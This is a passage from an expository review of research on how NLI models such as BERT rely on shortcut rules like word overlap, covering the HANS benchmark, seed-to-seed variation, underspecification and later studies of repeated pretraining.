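| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
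| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The rules are nested. Every complete grammatical unit in the premise is an unbroken run of its words, and every unbroken run contains only words from the premise. So a model that follows the overlap rule will fail all three kinds of counterexample, while one that follows only the constituent rule will fail only the constituent kind. To keep the results separate, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no pair for a broader rule also fell under a narrower one.

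They generated the pairs from templates, sentence patterns with slots for words. One template for the subsequence rule places a phrase such as "by the actor" after the subject, giving the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran". Each rule has five templates on which it succeeds and five on which it fails. Each template produced 1,000 pairs, so HANS contains 30,000, and in half of them the premise entails the hypothesis.

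Templates also allowed McCoy and colleagues to block other routes to the right answer. A model could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read, without comparing it to the premise. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either role; doctors and lawyers, for example, can visit each other. To avoid testing vocabulary, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in every construction the template needs. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this if "believed" appeared in its training data only with a noun as its object.

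### Four models, nearly the same failure

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis, without any information about their order. ESIM processes each sentence word by word. SPINN receives a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure, and follows it to combine words into phrases. The fourth model was the smaller version of BERT. Each model assigned one of MNLI's three labels, and the researchers counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment.

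| Model | MNLI | Entailed pairs: overlap | subsequence | constituent | Non-entailed pairs: overlap | subsequence | constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The four models score between 50% and 55% on HANS overall, which is close to chance. Splitting the scores by correct label shows that at least DA and ESIM were not guessing, because they got at most 3% of the non-entailed pairs right. A model that guessed between the two merged labels would get about half of those pairs right, and one that guessed evenly among MNLI's three labels would get 67%, because two of the three labels count as correct.

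A model that is wrong 97% of the time on a two-way question is giving the same wrong answer almost every time. A rule that assigns "entailment" to these sentences explains why the errors all go in one direction, which difficulty alone does not. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this pattern from the three rules before they ran the test. MNLI contains the three labels in nearly equal numbers, so the models can't have favoured "entailment" just because it was the most common label in training. But a habit of answering "entailment" when unsure would produce the same errors.

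People clearly find HANS harder than MNLI. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were right on 76% of a sample of HANS pairs, compared with the 92% that an earlier study reported for MNLI. But they were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed ones, so their errors reflect the difficulty of the pairs and show no sign of the overlap rule. These figures come from the 95 workers who answered every control question correctly. McCoy and colleagues excluded another 105, so an average worker would probably have done worse. Three linguists who had not heard of the project were right 97% of the time.

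### Why MNLI scores do not reveal the rule

A model can follow the overlap rule with no visible effect on its MNLI score because counterexamples are rare. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs that support or contradict each rule. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts and the total of 392,702 training pairs.

| Rule | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Rule is right on | Cost of failing every contradicting pair |
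|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% | 0.066 points |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% | 0.018 points |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% | 0.015 points |

The overlap rule applies to 2,419 pairs and is right on 2,158 of them, or about 89%. A model that got all 261 counterexamples wrong and every other pair right would still be 99.93% accurate overall.

If the evaluation data contain counterexamples at the same rate, a test of 10,000 pairs has about seven. If one model gets all seven right, another gets all seven wrong, and they are right on the same pairs otherwise, their scores differ by 0.07 percentage points. For a model with 84% accuracy, the standard error with 10,000 test pairs is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 10,000), or about 0.37 percentage points. The difference is about a fifth of that, too small to notice when comparing the two scores.

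Even the 261 counterexamples are only weak evidence against the rule, because another shortcut covers about half of them. In 133 pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the overlap rule and add an exception for these cases. The other 128 pairs require more than this exception. For example, "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

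The count depends on the method. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, nearly three times as many, presumably because they matched words differently. With their figure, the accuracy lost by failing every counterexample rises to 0.19 points, which is still smaller than the standard error.

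The strict overlap rule gives the right answer for only 2,158 MNLI training pairs, about 0.5% of the total, so almost all of BERT's 84% accuracy on MNLI must come from something else. McCoy and colleagues suggest that high MNLI scores may come from invalid rules instead of a deeper understanding of language. BERT could be using a looser rule under which more overlap makes entailment more likely, cue words in the hypothesis, or valid inference, and HANS does not measure how much each contributes.

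### Architecture or training data

The four models were trained on the same MNLI data but had different structures, so differences in their HANS results could reveal an effect of architecture. SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs, getting 6% and 11% right. McCoy and colleagues infer that MNLI does contain some evidence against the rules, and that SPINN's parse trees gave it an inductive bias that let it use this evidence.

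Most of that advantage disappears when we also count the entailed pairs. On the constituent pairs, SPINN answered "non-entailment" 11% of the time when that was right and 7% of the time when it was wrong. This four-point difference measures how well it told the two kinds apart, and for DA and ESIM the difference is zero. On the subsequence pairs, all three models have a difference of two points. SPINN was mostly a little more likely to answer "non-entailment", whether or not that was correct. *Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser* (2019) reports a similar pattern in four other models. Adding information from a parser made their accuracy on entailed and non-entailed HANS pairs much more balanced, but raised overall accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

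BERT separated the two kinds better, with differences of 11 points on overlap pairs and 14 on constituent pairs. McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether this came from its architecture or from its pretraining, which the other models lacked. Tu and colleagues later trained the same architecture on MNLI from random weights and showed that the advantage came from pretraining. The version without pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS, while the pretrained version, trained for just as long, scored 62.5%.

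DA's architecture prevents it from distinguishing "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors", because it ignores word order. BERT's architecture doesn't have this limitation. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet it got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. They conclude that BERT probably had the necessary grammatical information, but that training on MNLI did too little to make it use that information for inference. In support of this, every model except DA did well on HANS after they added similar pairs to its training data.

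Tu and colleagues tested the role of the data by removing non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the most word overlap. As they removed more, the HANS accuracy of most pretrained models fell to about 50%. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. The pretrained models had thus learned about exceptions to the overlap rule from a small minority of training pairs, and pretraining had made them better at learning from so few.

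### Artificial sentences and uneven results

HANS sentences are unlike the ones in models' training data. Few people would write "The lawyer by the actor ran". In one of the training sets used for *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021), sentences often have 20 or 30 words, and the two sentences in a pair share only one or two. HANS sentences are short, and the two in a pair share nearly all their words. A model might therefore fail on HANS even if it doesn't rely on the overlap rule in ordinary text.

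McCoy and colleagues answer part of this objection with a test set made by other researchers. It consists of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, with the two animals swapped. Its vocabulary and sentence construction differ from those of HANS. BERT classified all the entailed pairs correctly, but only 28% of the short non-entailed pairs and 26% of the long ones. The failure is therefore not limited to the HANS templates, although these sentences are just as artificial.

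A second problem is that BERT's results vary a great deal between templates. A model that strictly followed the overlap rule would score 100% on the entailed pairs and 0% on the non-entailed pairs for every construction. The table gives BERT's actual results on the pairs that test the overlap rule.

| Construction | Example of a non-entailed pair | Entailed pairs right | Non-entailed pairs right |
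|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | – | 0% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 100% | 0% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 99% | 18% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 100% | 25% |
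| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 77% | 39% |

Of the five constructions, only the swaps and passives fit the rule perfectly. The 39% on conjunctions overstates BERT's ability, because BERT also answered "non-entailment" for 23% of the entailed conjunctions. The remaining difference of 16 points is still more than a strict overlap rule would produce.

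One explanation is that BERT had learned the overlap rule together with some exceptions. Its results on conditional sentences suggest that these exceptions can be narrow. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" doesn't imply that the doctor resigned or that the lawyer danced. BERT rejected the clause after "if" about half the time but never rejected the other clause. It may have learned that a clause directly after "if" is doubtful without learning what a conditional means. Exceptions would also explain why BERT did better on constituent pairs than on subsequence pairs, even though the constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the constructions they chose for the subsequence rule may instead have been harder.

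The percentages also come from a single training run. In later work by McCoy and colleagues, accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55% across runs that differed only in random seed.

### Unfamiliar constructions

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a more fundamental objection. They separate two properties of a feature, such as high word overlap:

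- The **probability of necessity** is the chance that an example would lose its label if the feature were different.
- The **probability of sufficiency** is the chance that an example without the feature or the label would gain the label if we added the feature.

The director's name in a film review has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, since changing it does not affect whether the review is positive. A model should ignore it. Word overlap, however, has a high probability of necessity. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the hypothesis removes the entailment. A competent reader also depends on overlap, but it is a mistake to treat it as sufficient.

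This makes a fair test harder to design. If a model should ignore a feature, researchers can change that feature and check whether the answer stays the same. To test whether a model treats overlap as sufficient, they must keep the overlap and change something else that reverses the label, such as the word order or an added "probably". A model can then fail because it hasn't learned what the added element means, even if it would use that element correctly once it had.

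Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with pairs from MNLI's development data in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. BERT was right on only 12.9% of the non-entailed HANS pairs but on 82.5% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs. For the larger version of RoBERTa, the figures were 56.2% and 93.6%. Joshi and colleagues note that passives and adverbs such as "probably" are rare in MNLI, so part of the failure on HANS may come from unfamiliar constructions.

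These results rule out the claim that BERT answers "entailment" whenever overlap is high, but it could still be following the stricter rule. At a threshold of 80%, a six-word hypothesis can contain one word that isn't in the premise, such as "not" or "never", and BERT could get such a pair right from the negation alone. It was also 14 points less accurate on the non-entailed MNLI pairs than on the entailed ones, as we would expect if overlap made it more likely to answer "entailment".

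Unfamiliar constructions are a poor explanation for the subject-object swaps. "The senators mentioned the artist" is a simple sentence, and the hypothesis has the same structure, but MNLI rarely contains pairs in which the two nouns change places. BERT's 0% on these swaps is the best evidence in HANS that it failed to apply word order to inference. The results on passives are harder to interpret. BERT accepted both the entailed and the non-entailed passives every time, which would happen if it followed the overlap rule or if it had never learned how passives work.

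HANS cannot exclude another explanation, that models answer "entailment" whenever they are unsure. Every pair in it has complete overlap, so such a model would produce the same pattern as one that responded to overlap. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, found some evidence of this default. They took MNLI pairs on which BERT had low confidence and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words. This reduces the number of matching words, so a model that relied on overlap should have moved away from entailment. Instead, BERT's accuracy rose by 18 points on the entailed pairs and fell by 29 points on the contradictions, so its answers shifted towards entailment. Substituting, swapping or deleting characters had similar effects.

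Bhargava and colleagues suggest that BERT may rely on any remaining overlap when the damage hides subtler clues. The overlap rule could then still explain the results, but their experiment does not distinguish this from a default to "entailment". A better control would use short template sentences like those in HANS, with little overlap and no other reason to expect entailment. If the model still answered "entailment", overlap could not be the cause.

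### How far the 2019 scores generalize

BERT's failure on HANS depended partly on how long it was trained. Tu and colleagues trained it for up to 20 passes through MNLI instead of the usual three or four. Its MNLI accuracy stopped improving after about three passes, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth, because the few non-entailed pairs with high word overlap took longer to learn. Anyone who stopped training when MNLI accuracy levelled off would have missed the later gains on HANS, with no way to tell from the MNLI score.

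Bhargava and colleagues found that published HANS scores for the smaller BERT ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. Their own implementation, with no change to the architecture, averaged 69% over 16 runs and matched the original experiment's MNLI score of 84%. The larger BERT averaged 77.8% on HANS and the larger RoBERTa 82.1%, while versions of BERT much smaller than the one McCoy and colleagues used stayed near 50%. Size was not the only factor, since ALBERT, a variant that reuses the same weights in several layers, scored about 70% with fewer weights than some of the models that failed.

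Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns against treating failures of older models as limits of current ones. Bowman, who helped create SNLI and MNLI, looked at ten 2021 conference papers analysing pretrained language models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a 2020 model with a similar design, reached 96%.

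## 2019 to 2020: equal scores, different generalization from the same training

In *BERTs of a feather*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times to measure how much BERT's HANS results depend on the training run. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes through the same training data. Only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training pairs varied.

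### One hundred runs of BERT

On the 9,815 MNLI development pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. Two runs that are each wrong about 16% of the time could disagree on up to 32% of the pairs, so an average disagreement of 6.9% means the runs mostly made the same mistakes. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526. On the remaining 2,763 pairs, or 28%, some runs were right and others wrong.

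Some of the 526 pairs have doubtful labels, and others require counting or everyday knowledge, such as what nodding looks like. A few have high word overlap without entailment. In one, a man leaves the horse Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, but the hypothesis is that he borrowed Whitebelly. McCoy and colleagues take the failures on such pairs as further evidence that the models use the overlap rule.

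On HANS, every run got at least 93% of the entailed pairs right in each of the three categories. The runs differed on the non-entailed pairs, most of all on those that test the overlap rule, where accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The table shows the results for all five overlap constructions and several of the others.

| Non-entailed pair | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overlap rule** | | | |
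| The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. → The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. → The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |
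| **Subsequence rule** | | | |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned. → The managers heard the secretary. | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| **Constituent rule** | | | |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 14% | 41% | 70% |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. → The doctors resigned. | 0% | 0% | 3% |

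The 0% on subject-object swaps in the original HANS paper was unusually low but not extreme, since the mean was 19% and the standard deviation 17 points. It is evidence that one fine-tuned model ignored word order on these pairs, but not that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI always produces such a model.

The better runs separated non-entailed overlap pairs from entailed ones, rather than simply answering "non-entailment" more often, as SPINN mostly did. The run that scored 55% on the non-entailed pairs answered "non-entailment" for at most 7% of the entailed ones, a difference of at least 48 points. The run that scored 5% hardly separated them, with a difference of at most three points.

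These results still don't show that the better runs understood syntax. No run got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right, although a passive reverses who did what just as a swap does. The highest scores were 14% on non-entailed subsequence pairs and 24% on non-entailed constituent pairs. Combining the best result from each of the six categories would give only 65% on HANS overall. Many runs labeled the clause directly after "unless" as not entailed but almost never did so for the other clause, the same pattern the original run showed with "if". The better runs seem to have learned more exceptions to the rules, or broader ones, than the others.

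McCoy and colleagues note that others had already seen such variation on artificial tasks. In one study, 50 networks trained to replace symbols all scored above 99% on ordinary test data, but between almost 0% and over 90% on some other inputs. The training sets for those tasks deliberately left out certain kinds of example, while MNLI was not designed to be ambiguous. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions with about equal loss, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. They also expected that repeating the pretraining would produce even more variation, and a group at Google tested this the following year. Later researchers examined the loss surface between McCoy and colleagues' 100 models.

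### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), from the Google group, places the BERT results in a more general setting. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data, because the better ones can't be identified by held-out accuracy alone.

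Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. This rate is 0.3 per day if β is 1.3 per day and D is one day, and also if β is 0.4 per day and D is ten days. Both versions fit the early case numbers equally well, but infections peak at about 3% of the population in the first and 40% in the second. An algorithm that fits β and D to early data will return one pair or another depending on where its search starts.

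Underspecification differs from what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, in which the shortcut improves accuracy on data like the training data. They mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks carry information from the doctor's examination that may not be visible in the photograph, so a model that ignored them would score worse on held-out pictures. We would expect every well-trained model to use the marks and to fail in the same way when they are missing. With underspecification, a model that avoids the shortcut would score just as well, so repeated training runs can differ in whether they use it, and removing the shortcut need not lower accuracy on the usual test.

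Both problems may occur in MNLI. When the right label is debatable, a "never" in the hypothesis is evidence that the worker was asked for a contradiction, so a model that ignores such cue words may lose some accuracy. Following the overlap rule has no such benefit, because a model that got the rule's few counterexamples right would score slightly higher.

The passives are hard to place in either category because all 100 runs failed on them, even though high MNLI accuracy does not require this failure. When several behaviors are compatible with the same held-out accuracy, training may still produce the same one every time, through its inductive bias or because the data contain too few passives to learn from. So although variation between runs is good evidence of underspecification, a lack of variation does not show that the data determined the behavior.

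### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues use the term stress test for a test of behaviour that ordinary held-out data don't check, and distinguish three kinds:

- A **stratified evaluation** divides an ordinary test set by some feature and compares accuracy between the parts. They did this with a classifier of skin conditions, comparing its accuracy across skin types.
- A **shifted evaluation** draws the test data from a distribution P′ that differs from the training distribution P in a chosen way. Examples are pixelated photographs, retinal images from an unfamiliar type of camera, and HANS.
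- A **contrastive evaluation** changes one input at a time and checks whether the output changes when it should not, or stays the same when it should change. For example, researchers can replace "he" with "she" in a sentence where gender is irrelevant.

The first two kinds produce an average for a group of inputs. A contrastive evaluation gives a result for each matched set of inputs, so it can reveal a dependence that is not visible in an average.

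In each experiment, the researchers train a model several times with small changes, usually only to the random seed, and confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal. They then run the stress test and check how much the results vary, whether held-out accuracy predicts that variation, and whether the variation reflects systematic differences between the models.

Fifty image classifiers trained with different seeds had a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. The evidence from the skin classifier is weaker, because most of the variation within skin types could have been sampling noise. Only one of the four types examined showed signs of a systematic difference, and D'Amour and colleagues describe that result as exploratory.

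### Five pretrainings with twenty fine-tunings each

For language, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger BERT five times on the same text with different seeds. They fine-tuned each one 20 times on MNLI, again giving 100 models. These scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the familiar kinds of text and between 83.8% and 84.7% on the unfamiliar ones, but most of their stress-test scores varied much more.

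The researchers also fine-tuned the five versions on two other tasks to study gender stereotypes. In one, the model rates how similar two sentences are. The researchers had it compare "a doctor is walking" first with "a woman is walking" and then with "a man is walking", and took the difference between the two ratings. If a model doesn't associate doctors with a gender, the expected difference is zero. They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States.

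Across the 100 models, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while performance on the task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. On the second task, deciding which person a pronoun refers to, the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, with accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different kinds of pronoun-resolution systems, so the correlation varied about as much between seeds as between types of system.

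The next table shows how much each result depended on the pretraining seed and how well ordinary test performance predicted it. The F statistic compares the variation between the five pretrainings with the variation among fine-tunings of the same pretraining, and averages about 1 if the pretraining seed makes no difference. The third column estimates the share of the variance that comes from the pretraining seed, calculated as (F − 1) / (F + 19) because each pretraining was fine-tuned 20 times. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on the ordinary test and the stress test.

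| Measure | F | Share from pretraining seed | Rank correlation with the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, familiar kinds of text | 1.71 | 3% | – |
| HANS | 4.95 | 16% | 0.07 |
| MNLI pairs with added word overlap | 9.99 | 31% | 0.08 |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 36% | 0.18 |
| MNLI pairs with added negation | 19.62 | 48% | 0.17 |
| MNLI pairs with spelling errors | 25.11 | 55% | 0.40 |
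| Gender correlation, sentence similarity | 9.66 | 30% | 0.21 |
| Gender correlation, pronouns | 7.91 | 26% | 0.08 |

The shares are rough because there were only five pretrainings, but they suggest that both stages of training matter and that most of the variation on HANS comes from fine-tuning. This fits the first experiment, in which all 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and still varied widely.

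The rank correlation of 0.07 between MNLI and HANS has a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. Picking the run with the best MNLI score would give little better HANS performance than picking a run at random. The 100 runs' MNLI scores are all within about a point of each other, and much of that difference is chance. MNLI accuracy can still be useful for comparing models that differ more, since MNLI and HANS scores can improve together. For instance, RoBERTa did better than BERT both on HANS and on MNLI pairs with high overlap.

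Scores on the stress tests also correlate only weakly with one another, except when the tests are closely related. HANS's correlations with the other tests range from about −0.1 to 0.2. A run that handles swapped subjects and objects well is therefore hardly more likely to handle misspellings or numbers well, so no single stress test can identify the generally robust runs.

### The connection to Breiman

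*Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021), a short comment for the twentieth anniversary of Breiman's paper, describes the Google project as a large-scale study of Rashomon effects. D'Amour noticed only after finishing the project that Breiman had included a small version of the same experiment, in which he trained a small neural network 100 times. Tests such as HANS add a way to see which differences between such networks matter for a particular use.

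Underspecification is narrower than the Rashomon effect because it concerns only the models that a given training procedure can return, while a Rashomon set can include models that no training run would find. Researchers can study underspecification in a network the size of BERT by running the procedure again. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because changing only the seed explores a small part of what other reasonable choices, such as a different learning rate, might produce.

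D'Amour argues that the Rashomon effect grew over the last decade, although one might expect it to shrink as models improve, since a model that imitates nature closely enough might have to work as nature does. Accuracy rose because researchers turned to much larger and more flexible networks, which have many more ways to predict well on a test set. Near-perfect models must still agree on nearly all in-distribution inputs, but they can disagree on other inputs.

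D'Amour also doubts Breiman's remedy of averaging many models, because the average can do worse on a stress test than the best individual model. For example, on average only 19 of the 100 BERTs reject a given swap, so a majority vote could be right on at most about 38% of the swaps, while the best single run was right on 66%. But choosing that run requires knowing in advance that swaps matter.

### How much of the variation is noise

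Any finite test set makes some runs look better than others by luck. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and found that test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Jordan then split the test pictures in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so the "lucky" seeds had not produced better models.

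To separate luck from real differences, Jordan calculates how much accuracy would vary if each run's errors on different items were independent. If a share εᵢ of the runs gets item i wrong, that variance is (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) for a test of n items. Jordan subtracts this from the observed variance and makes a tiny correction to estimate how much the runs' accuracy differs on the whole distribution behind the test set. For CIFAR-10, this left a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

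Jordan found two exceptions. One was fine-tuning the larger BERT on a small paraphrase dataset, where the real standard deviation was about 2.1 points, compared with 0.2 for the smaller BERT. The other was testing on data that differ from the training data. A thousand classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, had a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan's results support the pattern in the BERT experiments, where scores hardly differ on familiar data and differ more on unfamiliar data.

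HANS raises a further difficulty because its pairs come from templates. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, fine-tuned several models ten times each and split the variance of their accuracy into two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

Here N is the number of test items, and Cᵢ is 1 if a run gets item i right and 0 otherwise. The first part is the variance that would remain if the items were independent. The second is large when many items tend to be right or wrong together. The table gives the square root of each part for BERT, in percentage points.

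| Test set | Total | Independent part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

On HANS, less than 1% of the variance comes from pairs that change independently. The rest comes from pairs that change together, and Zhou and colleagues found that these form blocks matching the templates. For the subject-object swaps, with 1,000 independent pairs and a mean accuracy of 19%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. If all 1,000 pairs always changed together, it would be 39 points. Across the 100 BERT runs, the standard deviation was 17 points.

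The thousand swap pairs are thus closer to a few questions asked many times than to a thousand separate questions. This makes HANS scores unstable, but the differences between runs are still real. The shared part in the formula of Zhou and colleagues is almost exactly the quantity that Jordan uses to estimate real differences. The runs differ reliably on sentences like those the HANS templates produce, but those sentences are so alike that the result is weak evidence about syntax in general.

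One pair of items shows that a shifting preference for one label does not fully explain the shared changes. "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" entails that the author encouraged the lawyer, but "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" does not entail that they did. The covariance between these two items was 0.278, the highest possible for ten runs, so five runs got both right and the other five got both wrong. A run that simply favoured "entailment" would have got the first right and the second wrong.

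Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the instability came from stopping training at an unlucky moment. They used 80% of the HANS pairs to choose the best point in each run and tested on the other 20%. Mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation hardly changed, from 1.57 to 1.51 points. They concluded that different seeds do produce models that perform differently. They recommend reporting several runs and both parts of the variance, and building test sets with more varied sentences.

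### Repeated pretraining of later models

Most researchers cannot afford to pretrain a model repeatedly, so for years they drew conclusions about BERT from one set of published weights. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of the smaller BERT, each pretrained with a different seed. Pretraining each one took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. On most standard tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than them at answering questions about a passage. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of this. Sellam and colleagues repeatedly resample both the seeds and the test items and see how much a result changes, to judge whether it holds for the training procedure and not just for one model.

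Later text-generating models show a similar mix of stable scores and unstable answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of the Pythia language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. For each size, average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was nearly the same across runs, except for two runs of the largest model whose training had become unstable. But agreement on individual questions was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a question with four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two runs choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

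These benchmarks were not built to reveal shortcuts, so they don't show whether the Pythia runs follow different rules. The study also tested for gender bias, and the results varied considerably between seeds. Unlike D'Amour and colleagues, van der Wal and colleagues conjecture that this variation comes from unreliable tests, with too few or poorly written items, and not from real differences in bias. The variance calculations above would be one way to check this.

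Larger models may vary somewhat less from seed to seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different random seeds. The models quickly became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. Convergence was also less reliable for rare words than for common ones. If the same is true of rare constructions, differences between seeds would last longest on the kind of sentence that HANS tests.

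The clearest recent evidence that such differences matter comes from an artificial task. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small networks on statements about distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities. The networks never saw the cities' coordinates and had to infer their positions. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training example, all four cities came either from the Americas or from the rest of the world, and the main test mixed the two groups.

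The networks' final pretraining losses lay within 5% of one another, and after fine-tuning the median network answered 89% of new questions of the familiar kind correctly. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 networks reached 30%. Just two of those 15 were among the tenth of the networks with the lowest pretraining loss. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed, the reverse of the pattern for BERT on HANS. A successful combination of starting weights and data order did not stay successful when Yang and Park changed either one, so neither explained a good result alone.

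They also tested whether the difference lay in the networks' activations, the values computed partway through. They trained two poor networks to reproduce a good network's activations, and continued to do so during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training a poor network to reproduce the good one's outputs instead made their predictions more alike but left accuracy at about 7%. Agreement on ordinary inputs was therefore not enough to transfer the good network's ability to generalize. The experiment does not show which property of the activations matters, and 28% is well below the good network's score of at least 40%.

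Yang and Park found seed differences in the Pythia models too. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that require combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten seeds of the 160-million-weight model, and from 30% to 54% across those of the 410-million-weight model. The larger models were better on average but no more consistent, at least on this task. Both sizes are very small by current standards. The largest repeatedly pretrained models that van der Wal and colleagues mention are a set of ten with 7 billion weights each, but their creators have not released them, so outside researchers cannot stress-test them.

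## From 2018: why a network learns one rule and not another

Random seeds affect which rule a network learns, but they don't make all rules equally likely. For example, all 100 BERT runs failed on passives. To find out what favours one rule over another, researchers need a cleaner dataset than MNLI, which contains many overlapping cues and a few counterexamples to each. They write training data that fit two rules equally well, then test the network on inputs where the rules give different answers. Since the training data don't favour either rule, the rule the network learns reveals its inductive bias.

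### Two rules for English questions

The standard example comes from linguistics. English forms a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "does", to the front of the sentence. "My walrus can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus giggle?" A learner could infer either of two rules from this:

- **Linear rule:** move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
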